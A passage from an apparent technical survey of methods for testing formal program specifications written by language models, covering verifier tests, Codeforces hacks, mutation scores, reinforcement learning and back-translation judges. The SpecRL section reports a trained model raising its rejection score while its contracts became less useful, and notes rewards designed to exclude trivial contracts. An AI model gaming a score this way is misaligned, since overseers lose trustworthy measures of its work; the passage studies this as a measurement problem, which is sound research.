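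The most extreme case was Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates to produce many candidate clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier approved its contracts for 94 percent of the functions in the smaller of two collections, more than for any model, but only 2 percent reached the three-quarters mark for both postcondition scores. A verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps them all, including contradictory ones. Of its approved contracts that had a postcondition, 90.7 percent ruled out every valid input in the tests, much like the "false" in the table.

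Two doctoral students also rated 100 of the contracts without seeing the scores. Their judgments of whether a contract was adequate matched the two postcondition scores in 67 cases. Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that ruled out valid inputs, which supports testing preconditions and postconditions separately.

The scores also helped coding agents revise their contracts. With access to the scores, Codex wrote verified contracts that met the threshold for 75 percent of tasks in one collection of 120, up from 60 percent, and for 41 percent in another, up from 25 percent. These results are on tests Codex had not seen. Claude Code and a purpose-built agent gained less, and three of the six comparisons were not statistically significant. In the first collection, however, the share of Claude Code's contracts that the verifier approved fell from 86 to 74 percent, because stronger postconditions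 are harder to prove.

### Tests that rule out every other output

Faria and colleagues use a stricter kind of test. They gave language models Dafny programs with a comment describing each one and a set of tests, and asked for the contracts and whatever else the proofs needed. When Dafny checks a call to a function, it looks only at the function's contract and ignores the body. Take a function that finds a value in a list and returns a position where it occurs, counting from 0, or -1 if it is absent:

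```
i := LinearSearch([3,2,1,3], 2)
assert i = 1
```

The assertion passes only if the contract forces i to be 1. Lahiri's method would try a few wrong outputs for this input, but a successful proof here rules out every wrong output. Lahiri rejected a similar check because it fails correct specifications that allow several outputs, such as [4,5] and [5,4]. Faria and colleagues solve this by listing every right output in the test. The value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, so its test asserts that i is 0 or 3.

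In one attempt at this contract, Claude Opus 4.5 required that the value be absent if the result is -1 and that the result be a correct position if it is 0 or more. None of the tests passed, because these conditions also allow -2. Adding "the result is at least -1" fixed it. Another attempt also required the result to be the *first* position where the value occurs. The program does return the first position, since it searches from the left, but the comment doesn't require that. All the tests passed, because a postcondition that is too strong still proves everything the tests need.

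To catch this, Faria and colleagues add assertions that should fail. When the program looks for 3, the verifier shouldn't be able to prove that i is 0. A call to binary search with an unsorted list should also fail to verify. If it verifies, the precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted. However, these tests pass when a proof fails, so a bad contract will also pass if the verifier only lacks a hint.

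Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, produced annotations that passed the verifier for 108 of the 110 programs within eight attempts. The researchers compared the contracts for all 110 with contracts written by experts and judged 106 to be logically equivalent. The search function was one of the four exceptions. The other three had preconditions that left out something in the comment, such as that an array must not be empty, although the programs worked without it. After the researchers checked these four against tests that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct contracts for all of them. But the researchers had already identified the four by comparing them with the experts' contracts.

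This is far better than the 35.6 percent from *Spec-Harness*, and the set-up explains some of the difference. The models were newer and could read the program, the tests and the verifier's error messages, and the researchers had written the tests to expose weak contracts. It is harder to say how much the tests contributed. The researchers read 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out syntax errors and timeouts, and only seven had a program that met its contract but a contract too weak to pass the tests.

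### Tests from programming contests

Agarwal and colleagues took their tests from people who were trying to break programs. *Verus-SpecGym* contains 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and each task has four kinds of example. They illustrate these with a simpler task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or -1 if it is absent:

| Kind of example | Example | A specification that gets it wrong |
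|---|---|---|
| valid input | find 20 in [10,20,20,20,30] | requires each number to be larger than the last |
| invalid input | find 2 in [3,2,3] | checks only the length of the list |
| right output | -1 for 24 in [10,20,20,20,30] | allows only positions in the list |
| wrong output | 3 for 20 in [10,20,20,20,30] | accepts any position that holds 20 |

The contest's official tests supply valid inputs and right outputs. Most of the other examples come from "hacks", in which a Codeforces contestant proposes an input that might break a rival's program that has passed the official tests. If the site rejects the input, it becomes an example of an invalid input. If the site accepts it, the rival's program runs on it, and the site's checker decides whether the output is right or wrong. These wrong outputs are mistakes that real programs made, unlike wrong outputs created by adding a random number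 to an array. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

Six models had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 for each task. They could use the verifier and see three sample tests, none of which showed an invalid input or a wrong output. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test.

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
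|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scores within six points of Gemini on acceptance but 20 points lower when the specifications must also reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Of its specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected.

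Some of the failures have little to do with meaning. Many specifications from the three open models at the bottom of the table did not compile. A model can also write a wrong specification for a task it can solve in code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks that have a single right output per input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. When they asked for a Python program instead, the model solved 153 of them.

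GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications. Of 191 that compiled but failed at least one test, it called 49 (26 percent) correct. It therefore caught about three quarters of the bad ones, which would be useful to someone without tests. But this figure alone doesn't show whether its rejections are reliable, because a judge that rejected every specification would catch all the bad ones. A model may also repeat its own misreading when it judges its own work, and a different judge might do better or worse.

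### Who supplies the examples

In all these studies, the right answers were settled beforehand. *Spec-Harness* took them from existing Java code, counting whatever a function returned as right. That suits a tool for describing code, but if the code has a bug, a contract must describe the bug to pass the tests.

*CodeSpecBench* (2026) uses an online judge, a website that marks solutions to programming problems. A language model proposes inputs, and the judge sorts them into valid and invalid until there are 50 of each. To get wrong outputs, *CodeSpecBench* runs a range of submitted solutions and keeps any output that differs from the recorded answer. This works for tasks with one right output per input. In the shared-elements task, however, the recorded answer is [4,5], so this method would label [5,4] wrong and penalize a specification that correctly accepted both. Codeforces checkers avoid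 this problem when they recognize every valid answer.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) applies Lahiri's idea in the proof assistant Rocq, using the tests that come with HumanEval. The researchers then compare the passing specifications with reference specifications they wrote by hand. The comparison covers inputs that the tests miss, but it requires an expert to first write the specification that the model was supposed to produce.

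A user with a new request has no contest archive, reference program or expert. They can write a few examples themselves, or a language model can propose some. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) investigates the second option for Alloy, a language for describing the structure of data. The model generates tests from the plain-language requirement. Many older test generators start from the specification instead, so if the specification is wrong, their tests will agree with the error. A model that starts from the request avoids this problem, but it may misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the specification.

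### Inputs that nobody listed

Wang and colleagues describe accepted and rejected pairs as "finite-sample evidence". A specification can pass every test and still be useless elsewhere. This one would get perfect scores from Lahiri's tool on the shared-elements test above:

```
if a = [3,4,5,6] and b = [5,7,4,10], then r = [4,5]
```

A specification with one such line for each of the three tests passes them all and allows any output for every other pair of lists. Daikon, the other older tool in the *Spec-Harness* study, writes postconditions much like this because it infers them from observed runs. For an absolute-value function, a typical Daikon postcondition applied only to three inputs from those runs and allowed any of three recorded results for each. The usual defence is to score specifications on tests that the writer has not seen, as *Verus-SpecGym* and *Spec-Harness* do.

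Agarwal and colleagues found that the chance of catching a faulty specification rose quickly as they added tests, then levelled off because further tests mostly repeated failures that earlier ones had exposed. This is a reason to stop adding tests of the same kind, but a different kind of test might still expose failures the earlier ones missed.

Nobody chooses tests by randomly sampling the inputs that a program will meet in use. Contestants on Codeforces, for example, pick inputs that they expect to break programs. This makes their tests better at finding errors, but passing them does not show how often the specification might still be wrong. If the tests were a random sample, 78 passes and no failures would give 95 percent confidence that the specification is wrong on fewer than about 4 percent of inputs.

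The three tests for the shared-elements task contain no repeated values, so they can't separate the each-value-once formula from the item-by-item one. Altering the outputs doesn't help, because the tool changes only the outputs and never tries an input such as [1,2,2]. Dropping or inserting an element always changes how often some value occurs, and both formulas fix those counts exactly, so both get a rejection score of 1. One more test would separate them, with the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] and the right output [2]. To write it, someone has to think of repeated values and know that this user wants only one 2.

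## Testing a specification on deliberately broken programs

Dropping an element from [4,5] gives a wrong output, but not necessarily one that a faulty program would return. To get more realistic wrong outputs, a tester can take a program that already does the right thing, break it on purpose and run it. Software testers call the broken version a mutant, and they have long used mutants to find out whether a test suite notices errors. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, used them to score postconditions that language models had written from plain English. The procedure has four steps:

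1. Run the trusted program on a set of test inputs. A postcondition that rejects any of its outputs gets no score.
2. Make many broken copies of the program.
3. Run each copy on the same inputs and discard those whose outputs never differ from the trusted program's.
4. Count a mutant as rejected if the postcondition rejects its output on at least one input. The rejection score is the share of mutants rejected.

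This program suits a user who wants each shared value once:

```
r = []
for x in a:
    if x in b and x not in r:
        add x to r
return r
```

For the inputs [2,3,3,5] and [2,3,4] it returns [2,3]. Four small changes give four mutants. GPT-4's postcondition allows an element in the result only if it is in both lists, and it forbids repeats:

| Change to the program | Output | GPT-4's postcondition |
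|---|---|---|
| remove "and x not in r" | [2,3,3] | rejects it |
| replace "x in b" with "x not in b" | [5] | rejects it |
| delete "add x to r" | [] | accepts it |
| start at the second element of a | [3] | accepts it |

The rejection score is 0.5. The corrected postcondition, which also requires every shared element to appear, rejects all four.

The choice of inputs still matters. None of the exercise's three tests has a repeated value, and in each test the first element of the first list is missing from the second. The mutants in the first and last rows therefore return the same results as the trusted program on all three tests, and step 3 would discard them.

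### Where the broken programs come from

The traditional way to make mutants is to apply fixed rules, such as swapping + for -, turning < into <=, or deleting a statement. This is easy, but each mutant differs from the original in only one or two places. Endres and colleagues argued that real mistakes can involve larger changes, so they had GPT-3.5 write the mutants. It wrote 200 solutions to each exercise, and they kept the ones that failed a test. For exercises with few failures, they asked for 200 more solutions with a deliberate error. When several mutants failed exactly the same tests, they kept only one, which left between 4 and 233 mutants per exercise, with a median of 55.

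Mistakes that GPT-3.5 made while trying to write correct solutions were harder to reject than planted errors. GPT-4's best postconditions rejected 81 percent of these wrong solutions and 85 percent of the full set. For StarChat, a small open model, the figures were as low as 13 and 24 percent. The gap was in the same direction for every model and prompt, so a score based on planted errors probably makes a specification look better than it is.

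Mistakes that people actually made are even better evidence, but they are scarce. Zhang and Zhai (2026) point out in *POSTCONDBENCH* that a corrected program usually comes with only one recorded faulty version, which is not enough to show how tightly a specification constrains the program. Contest sites are an exception because many people attempt the same task, which let *Verus-SpecGym* collect many wrong outputs.

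Some changes to a program don't affect its output, and testers call the result an equivalent mutant. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 to n in steps of one, replacing "i < n" with "i != n" leaves every output the same. No correct specification can reject an equivalent mutant, so counting it would lower a good specification's score. Discarding mutants that match the original on every test removes the equivalent ones, but it also removes faulty ones whose errors the tests miss.

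### From mutants to real bugs

Endres and colleagues tried two prompts on the 164 exercises of HumanEval. When they asked GPT-4 to describe the whole function, 63 percent of its postconditions accepted every correct output, and these rejected 85 percent of the mutants on average. When they asked for only one aspect of the function, 77 percent accepted every correct output, but the average share of mutants rejected fell to 52 percent. They then read 900 single-aspect postconditions. Almost half included a check on the type of the result, for example that it is an integer. These type checks rejected only 27 percent of mutants, while equations for part of the result rejected 89 percent.

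Another test used Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from real Java projects. Each entry contains the faulty code, the repaired code and tests. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test of the repaired code and failed in at least one test of the faulty code. In one case, the documentation of a text formatter gave the maximum number of characters per line, and GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed it. The faulty formatter produced longer lines.

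The postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight. This figure combines the results from two models, GPT-4 and StarChat, and two prompts, with up to 40 postconditions for each function. The best single combination caught 47 bugs, or 9 percent. Identifying the successful postconditions required the repaired code, which a developer hunting for an unknown bug doesn't have. Even in the best combination, only 39 percent of the postconditions both compiled and held on the repaired code, so the developer would also have faced false alarms. On the other hand, Endres and colleagues used only the prompt that asks for one aspect, which gives weaker postconditions, and both models date from 2023.

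### Newer models on code from real projects

Zhang and Zhai tested later models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects in Python and Java. The functions average about 24 mutants each. Some mutants follow the rules of standard mutation tools. For the others, they blanked out one line of the function and had GPT-4o mini fill the gap with faulty code. They kept only mutants that fail the project's own tests.

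| Model | Accepts every right output | Also rejects every mutant | Same, without model-written mutants | Same, without rule-based mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.2% |

Claude's postconditions do best at accepting correct outputs, but GPT-5's do better when they must also reject every mutant. These results are averages over three set-ups, and in two of them the model could read the function's code. In the third, which is closest to a request for a new program, the model gets the comments but not the code, and the shares in the second column of figures fall to 17.7 percent for GPT-5 and 15.0 percent for Claude.

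A typical miss involves a Python function that computes the distance between two points. Claude's postconditions required the result to be non-negative, and zero exactly when the points coincide. One mutant starts the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0 when the points differ, so it returns about 5.1 instead of 5 for (0,0) and (3,4). The postconditions accept this wrong result. In a sample of 50 misses by GPT-5 and Claude, 78 percent occurred because the postconditions constrained the returned value too weakly.

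In another sample of 50 postconditions that failed on the correct code, 54 percent misused the specification language. When the prompt included a short guide to the language, 81.4 percent of Claude's answers accepted every correct output, but only 28.3 percent also rejected every mutant.

Removing mutants can never lower the share of postconditions that reject all the remaining ones, so only the size of the rises in the last two columns is informative. When Zhang and Zhai removed a random half of the model-written mutants, Claude's share rose by less than one point, to 21.6 percent. Removing all of them raised it by almost nine points. The model-written mutants therefore seem to overlap a good deal, but as a group they expose weaknesses that the rule-based ones miss. For the three open models, the rule-based mutants made the bigger difference. Adding a new kind of mutant is likely to help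 more than adding more of the same kind.

### Where the 39.5 percent comes from

Dai and colleagues took their figure for GPT-5, that 39.5 percent of its contracts rejected every mutant, from *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025). Richter and Wehrheim had the model write ten Python contracts for each HumanEval exercise and reused the mutants that Endres and colleagues had made.

Richter and Wehrheim describe the number in two ways. Their definition of the measure and the caption of their results table make it a share of the contracts without false alarms, as Dai and colleagues report. Their discussion of the results makes it a share of all the contracts. Since 81.1 percent of the contracts raised no false alarm, the difference is considerable:

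| If 39.5% is a share of | Share of all contracts good on both counts | Share of those without false alarms that reject every mutant |
|---|---|---|
| contracts without false alarms | about 32% | 39.5% |
| all contracts | 39.5% | about 49% |

The definition and the caption agree, so Dai and colleagues probably read the number correctly.

Neither part of the claim is based on a proof. "No false alarm" means CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program breaks its contract, found none for the correct program in 60 seconds. "Rejected every mutant" means each mutant broke the contract on at least one stored input known to trigger its bug. When CrossHair had to find such inputs itself, the share fell to 29.9 percent.

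Much of GPT-5's success came from writing preconditions. When Richter and Wehrheim used an older prompt for postconditions only, 13.0 percent of the resulting contracts raised no false alarm. One exercise, for example, is to find the largest prime factor of n, assuming that n is greater than 1. Without that precondition, CrossHair tried n = 1 on the correct program and reported a bug.

### Proving the broken program

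A verifier can check a broken program against a specification without test inputs. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) breaks a verified Dafny program and has Dafny check the mutant against the unchanged contract. If the proof succeeds, the contract accepts the mutant's output on every permitted input. The paper's opening example is a program that finds shared elements, and its postcondition uses a one-way implication, as GPT-4's did. It requires every returned element to be shared but allows shared elements to be left out. Deleting an `if` block makes the program always return an empty result, which still satisfies this postcondition.

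Amaral and colleagues' tool has 40 mutation rules, some adapted from tools for other languages and others based on likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects. They applied it to 794 programs and produced over 118,000 mutants. A mutant that still verifies may reveal a weak specification, but it may also be equivalent to the original program, so a person has to read it. They read 284 of the mutants that still verified and found five weak specifications.

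A mutant can fail to verify even when the contract is weak. To prove a program with a loop, Dafny usually needs invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through the loop. The mutant keeps the original program's invariants. If these are detailed, the mutant may break one of them, and the proof then fails even if the mutant's result satisfies the contract.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to read surviving mutants. Its tool runs each one alongside the original program on generated inputs until their outputs differ, which never happens if the mutant is equivalent. One function in the study computes how many rungs to add to a ladder, and its contract requires only that the result not be negative. The tool replaced the whole body with code that returns 0, which Dafny accepted. It then found that for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 and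 a climber who can reach 1 unit at a time, the original program returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

DafnyCert also looks for evidence that a contract is strong. It writes a short program that calls the function twice on the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the two results are equal. As in the tests of Faria and colleagues, Dafny uses only the contract, so a successful proof means the contract allows at most one output per input. Of the 3,910 functions that Silva and colleagues studied, 3,323 had contracts that allowed more than one. These included 19 that Misu and colleagues had labelled strong.

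However, a contract can allow more than one output without allowing a wrong one. DafnyCert counts a shared-elements contract that accepts both [4,5] and [5,4] as weak, though a user who doesn't care about order would accept either. It also counts a contract that fixes the order and requires [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] as strong, even if the user wants [2].

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a specification rejects all n of the wrong behaviours that someone tries. Let p be the share it wrongly admits in the whole population from which they came. If the n behaviours are independent draws, the chance that the specification rejects all of them is

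```
(1 - p)^n
```

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

```
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n),  which is about 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to -3.

| Wrong behaviours tried, all rejected | Share that may still get through | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 55 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
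| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Zhang and Zhai use roughly 25 mutants per function, and Endres and colleagues use a median of 55 per exercise. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* uses only ten wrong outputs per exercise, taken from mutants of the reference program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with specifications that passed for 28 percent of the exercises. Even if the ten outputs were independent draws, each of these specifications could still accept a quarter of all such wrong outputs.

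The 95 percent describes the method, not any particular specification. A specification that admits more than the calculated share would pass less than one time in twenty. Generating many candidates and keeping one that passes weakens this guarantee. If ten independent candidates each admit exactly the calculated share, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent.

Mutants of a single program are rarely independent, because several may change the same line and go wrong in the same way. Twenty-five mutants may then provide no more evidence than five or ten independent errors.

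The calculation also covers only errors drawn in the same way as the ones tried, so a perfect score on one kind of error is little evidence about another kind unless someone has measured how the two are related. In Zhang and Zhai's experiments, Claude wrote postconditions for Java functions from the comments alone. Of the postconditions that rejected every rule-based mutant, 25 percent admitted at least one model-written mutant. Of those that rejected every model-written mutant, only 6.1 percent admitted a rule-based one.

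Users often worry that the model misread their request, and mutation rules rarely imitate a misreading. Removing "and x not in r" from the shared-elements program happens to give the reading that keeps every item in the first list that occurs in the second. But item-by-item matching has to track how many copies it has used, and no single small edit produces that. A language model asked for 200 solutions might well write a program that does this. The procedure would still discard that program if the tests were the three without repeated values, because it returns the same results as the trusted program on those inputs.

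The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. A program that fails only on empty lists may be just one mutant among fifty, even if the user's system sends it an empty list every night.

### Training a model to raise the score

Huang and colleagues removed the contracts and invariants from Dafny programs and used a rejection score to train Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to write them again. Their method, SpecRL, tests contracts with wrong outputs instead of broken programs. A language model chooses inputs, the program computes the right outputs, and the language model proposes about 12 wrong outputs per program that a weak contract might accept.

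An answer earns 0.05 if it contains usable Dafny text, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if the proof succeeds. It can then earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to how many wrong outputs it rejects. Answers that change the program or contain an empty condition such as "ensures true" earn nothing. The model writes eight answers for each program, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

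Huang and colleagues compared this with an all-or-nothing reward for writing a contract provably at least as strong as a reference contract. One test program reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference contract required only that a matching item exist if the answer is yes, so a program could satisfy it by always answering no. The model trained on the all-or-nothing reward added that the answer must be yes if the *first* item matches. Its contract earned the full reward but rejected only five of eight wrong outputs. SpecRL's model wrote a contract that required the answer to be yes exactly when a matching item exists, which rejected all eight.

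On 232 longer programs not used in training, SpecRL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average rejection score from 18.2 to 24.3 percent. The share of programs that verified rose from about 5.4 to 10.4 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 19.6 percent on rejection and 11.1 percent on verification.

The rejection figures need careful interpretation. The 24.3 percent average must include contracts whose proofs failed, because the 10.4 percent of answers that verified could contribute at most 10.4 points. Some of the contracts with failed proofs may be too strong, and a contract that rejects everything gets a perfect rejection score. The wrong outputs in the evaluation also came from the same process as those in training. Two other results suggest that the contracts did improve. More of them verified, and the share that Dafny could prove at least as strong as the reference contract rose from 2.9 to 5.9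 percent.

In a further experiment, the score rose while the contracts became less useful. Huang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for a successful proof. Its rejection score was 29.4 percent, up from 22.2 percent with full SpecRL training, but fewer of its programs verified than the 1.7 percent that did before any reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at the rejection score would have chosen this version. Requiring a proof counteracts the problem because a contract that rejects the program's own output can't be proved.

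### When there is no program to trust

SpecRL's proof and rejection score both compare the contract with the program, so a contract has to reproduce any bug in the program to get the full score. Mutation scores have the same problem, because the trusted program is only a proxy for the user. Even well-studied proxies contain errors. HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval that Richter and Wehrheim used, corrects some of the original reference programs.

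Mutation is most useful where working code already exists, for example when a team wants a contract for a function it has relied on for years. It also helps researchers compare models on exercises with known solutions. It is less useful when a user asks for a new function, because there is no trusted program to break.

A language model could write the reference program from the same request, but that program might share the specification's misreading. If both kept repeated values when finding what two lists have in common, they would require [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. A program that returned [2] would then count as a mutant, and the test would score the specification higher for rejecting the answer the user wants.

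## Translating the specification back into plain language

When a user has no trusted program and no list of right answers, the request itself is the best remaining record of what they want. A solver can't compare English with a formula, but a language model can read both. The simplest design is a direct judge:

1. A model receives the request and the specification together.
2. The prompt asks whether the specification means what the request asks for.
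3. The model answers yes or no.

GPT-5.3-Codex did much the same when it judged its own Verus specifications, and it missed about a quarter of the faulty ones. Amster and colleagues suspect that the request itself gets in the way. A model that has just read "sort a list" expects a specification of sorting, so it is inclined to accept a formula that only requires increasing order. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore hides the request from the model that reads the formula:

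1. One model, the translator, receives only the specification and writes in plain English what it guarantees. This step is called back-translation.
2. Another model, the judge, receives the request and the translation, but not the specification.
3. The judge decides whether the two texts express the same guarantee and, if they don't, names the difference.

One of their test cases is a function that removes the front element of an array a and returns the rest as c:

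```
requires  |a| > 0
ensures   c = a[0..|a|-1]
```

Dafny counts positions from 0, and the slice a[i..j] starts at position i and stops just before position j. For [7,8,9] the contract therefore requires [7,8], although the user wants [8,9]. The translator, Claude Haiku 4.5, described the slice in English, writing that c contains every element of a except the last. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejected the contract because the user had asked to remove the first element.

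A small model can translate the specification back into plain language because models seem better at reading formal languages than writing them. Amster and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Wu and colleagues that Codex, an early coding model, translated from the proof assistant Isabelle into English far more reliably than from English into Isabelle.

### Clover, an earlier version

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses back-translation as one of six checks on a Dafny program. The method starts with code, a contract and a docstring, the English description that programmers put next to a function. Dafny checks that the code meets the contract. For each of the other five checks, GPT-4 rewrites one of the three items using only one of the others, and the tool compares the result with the original. In the back-translation check, GPT-4 writes three new docstrings from the contract, and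 separate calls decide whether they describe the same behaviour as the original. One match is enough to pass.

The six checks together accepted up to 87 percent of the correct programs in a hand-made collection of textbook exercises and rejected every wrong one. They also found six wrong programs in MBPP-DFY-50, an existing set written by people. Amster and colleagues report that back-translation alone accepted all 60 correct programs it was tried on, but with a single attempt it rejected only 40 to 70 percent of the wrong ones, depending on the kind of error.

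A judge could also have got every verdict right without understanding any of the contracts. The correct programs were all untouched originals and the wrong ones were all edited copies, so the judge only had to spot signs of editing, such as an odd extra condition.

### Testing claimcheck on 3,234 pairs

Amster and colleagues prevented this shortcut by editing correct specifications too. They took their Dafny pairs of request and contract from Clover's collection and the others from PutnamBench, which states the same competition problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

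| Language | Pairs | Matching, untouched | Matching, rewritten | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 1,296 | 293 | 338 | 665 |
| Isabelle | 920 | 285 | 325 | 310 |
| Rocq | 656 | 185 | 248 | 223 |
| Dafny | 362 | 62 | 118 | 182 |

The harmless rewrites include always-true clauses, double negations, and "if and only if" statements with their two sides swapped. For Dafny and Lean, the researchers proved by machine that each rewritten statement kept its meaning. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewriting rules that are valid for every statement.

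Most of the mismatches in the three proof languages come from negating the statement. Others change "for every" to "there is", and some in Lean change a number or swap < and <=. The Dafny mismatches come from Clover. In 62 of them, the contract is intact and the English has changed. For example, "swap two integers" becomes "assign the second integer to the first". All 182 mismatched Dafny items still pass the verifier.

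The results use a measure called macro recall:

```
macro recall = (share of matching pairs accepted
                + share of mismatched pairs rejected) / 2
```

A judge that accepted everything would score 50 percent. Its plain accuracy would be 57 percent, because matching pairs are in the majority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in all of these tests:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
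|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct judge with list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Back-translation, judge also gets the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Back-translation, judge gets only English | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The list in the second row names harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. claimcheck's judge has the same list, so the fairest comparison is between the second and last rows, which shows a gain of 4.2 to 6.0 points. The margin of error is about ±2 points for the proof languages and about ±3 for Dafny.

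Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck accepted about 87 percent of the matching statements, compared with about 71 percent for the direct judge with the list, but it rejected only 88.4 percent of the mismatched statements, down from 95.9 percent. That is roughly 105 fewer false alarms and 50 more missed errors. Someone who reads every rejected specification by hand might prefer claimcheck, but someone who trusts whatever passes would be better off with the direct judge. The trade-off was weaker in the other languages. The share of mismatches rejected fell by at most 3.3 points in Isabelle and Rocq, and in Dafny it rose from 92.3 to 94.5 percent. One possible reason is that only the Lean items include systematic changes to numbers and inequalities, which an English summary can easily leave vague.

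### What hiding the request contributes

Amster and colleagues tested which parts of claimcheck mattered by changing one at a time. When they gave the translator the request as well as the formula, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of mismatches rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of matching pairs accepted held steady or rose. This fits their suspicion about the direct judge, since a translator that has seen the request is more likely to describe what the user wants instead of what the formula requires.

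When the judge saw the specification as well as the translation, its average score fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points. In the three proof languages, its acceptance rate for matching statements fell by about 10 to 12 points. The average fell by less than half that much, so the judge must also have rejected somewhat more of the mismatched statements.

Removing the translation step from this version lowered its score by another 2.8 to 6.0 points, putting it below the direct judge that had the list. The researchers also deleted from the list some rewrites they had used to build the collection. Macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not acting as an answer key.

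The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. These are the ranges across the four languages:

| Judge | Direct | Direct with list | Back-translation, judge also gets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8% | 92.2–95.6% | 92.8–96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6–84.0% | 83.0–88.9% | 83.5–91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0% | 69.7–84.0% | 82.0–87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7–75.1% | 54.3–80.3% | 77.9–83.8% |

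Back-translation greatly improved the two weakest judges, raising DeepSeek's score by up to 27 points over its score as a direct judge. For Gemini, it changed the score by less than a point in any language once the direct judge had the list. Gemini as a direct judge with the list also beat the best version of claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all four languages. On this evidence, someone with access to a strong judge gains little from the extra step. However, only Claude was tested in the fully blind version, which was the better one for it. Gemini might still gain a little from that version, though its scores are already so high that it has little room to improve.

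### When the direct judge did better

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in an earlier comparison. In *Mathesis*, they built a system that translates problems from China's university entrance exam into Lean and then tries to prove them. To choose a way of checking the translations, they tried three methods on model-written Lean statements that people had labelled as right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3 did all the translating and judging.

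| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer, which checks part by part | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision here is the share of accepted statements that are right, and recall is the share of right statements that the method accepts. The paper's discussion is not consistent about this and at one point treats low recall as missing errors. But it later blames "false positives" for wrong statements that slipped through, which fits the definitions given here. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

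```
F1 = 2PR / (P + R)
```

So back-translation rejected half of the right statements, while the direct judge accepted all of them along with many wrong ones.

Part of the conflict with claimcheck may come from the choice of measure. F1 gives no credit for rejecting a wrong statement. If 73 percent of the statements in the sample were right, a judge that accepted everything would get the direct judge's precision and recall exactly. Its macro recall would be only 50 percent. Macro recall depends on the make-up of the sample, and the published precision and recall imply these values:

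| Share of statements that are right | Macro recall, direct judge | Macro recall, back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 72% |
| 70% | 57% | 71% |

If more than about 60 percent of the sample was right, back-translation would have won on the measure that Amster and colleagues use.

However, the measure can't explain why back-translation rejected half of the right statements. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, but the claimcheck results suggest that a weak judge alone should have given back-translation an advantage. A weak translator is a more likely cause, because a poor translation makes a good statement look wrong. The prompts may matter too. claimcheck's prompts tell the translator to leave out structure that carries no meaning and tell the judge which rewrites are harmless. The tool's developers also dropped an earlier instruction to be strict and flag a mismatch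 when in doubt.

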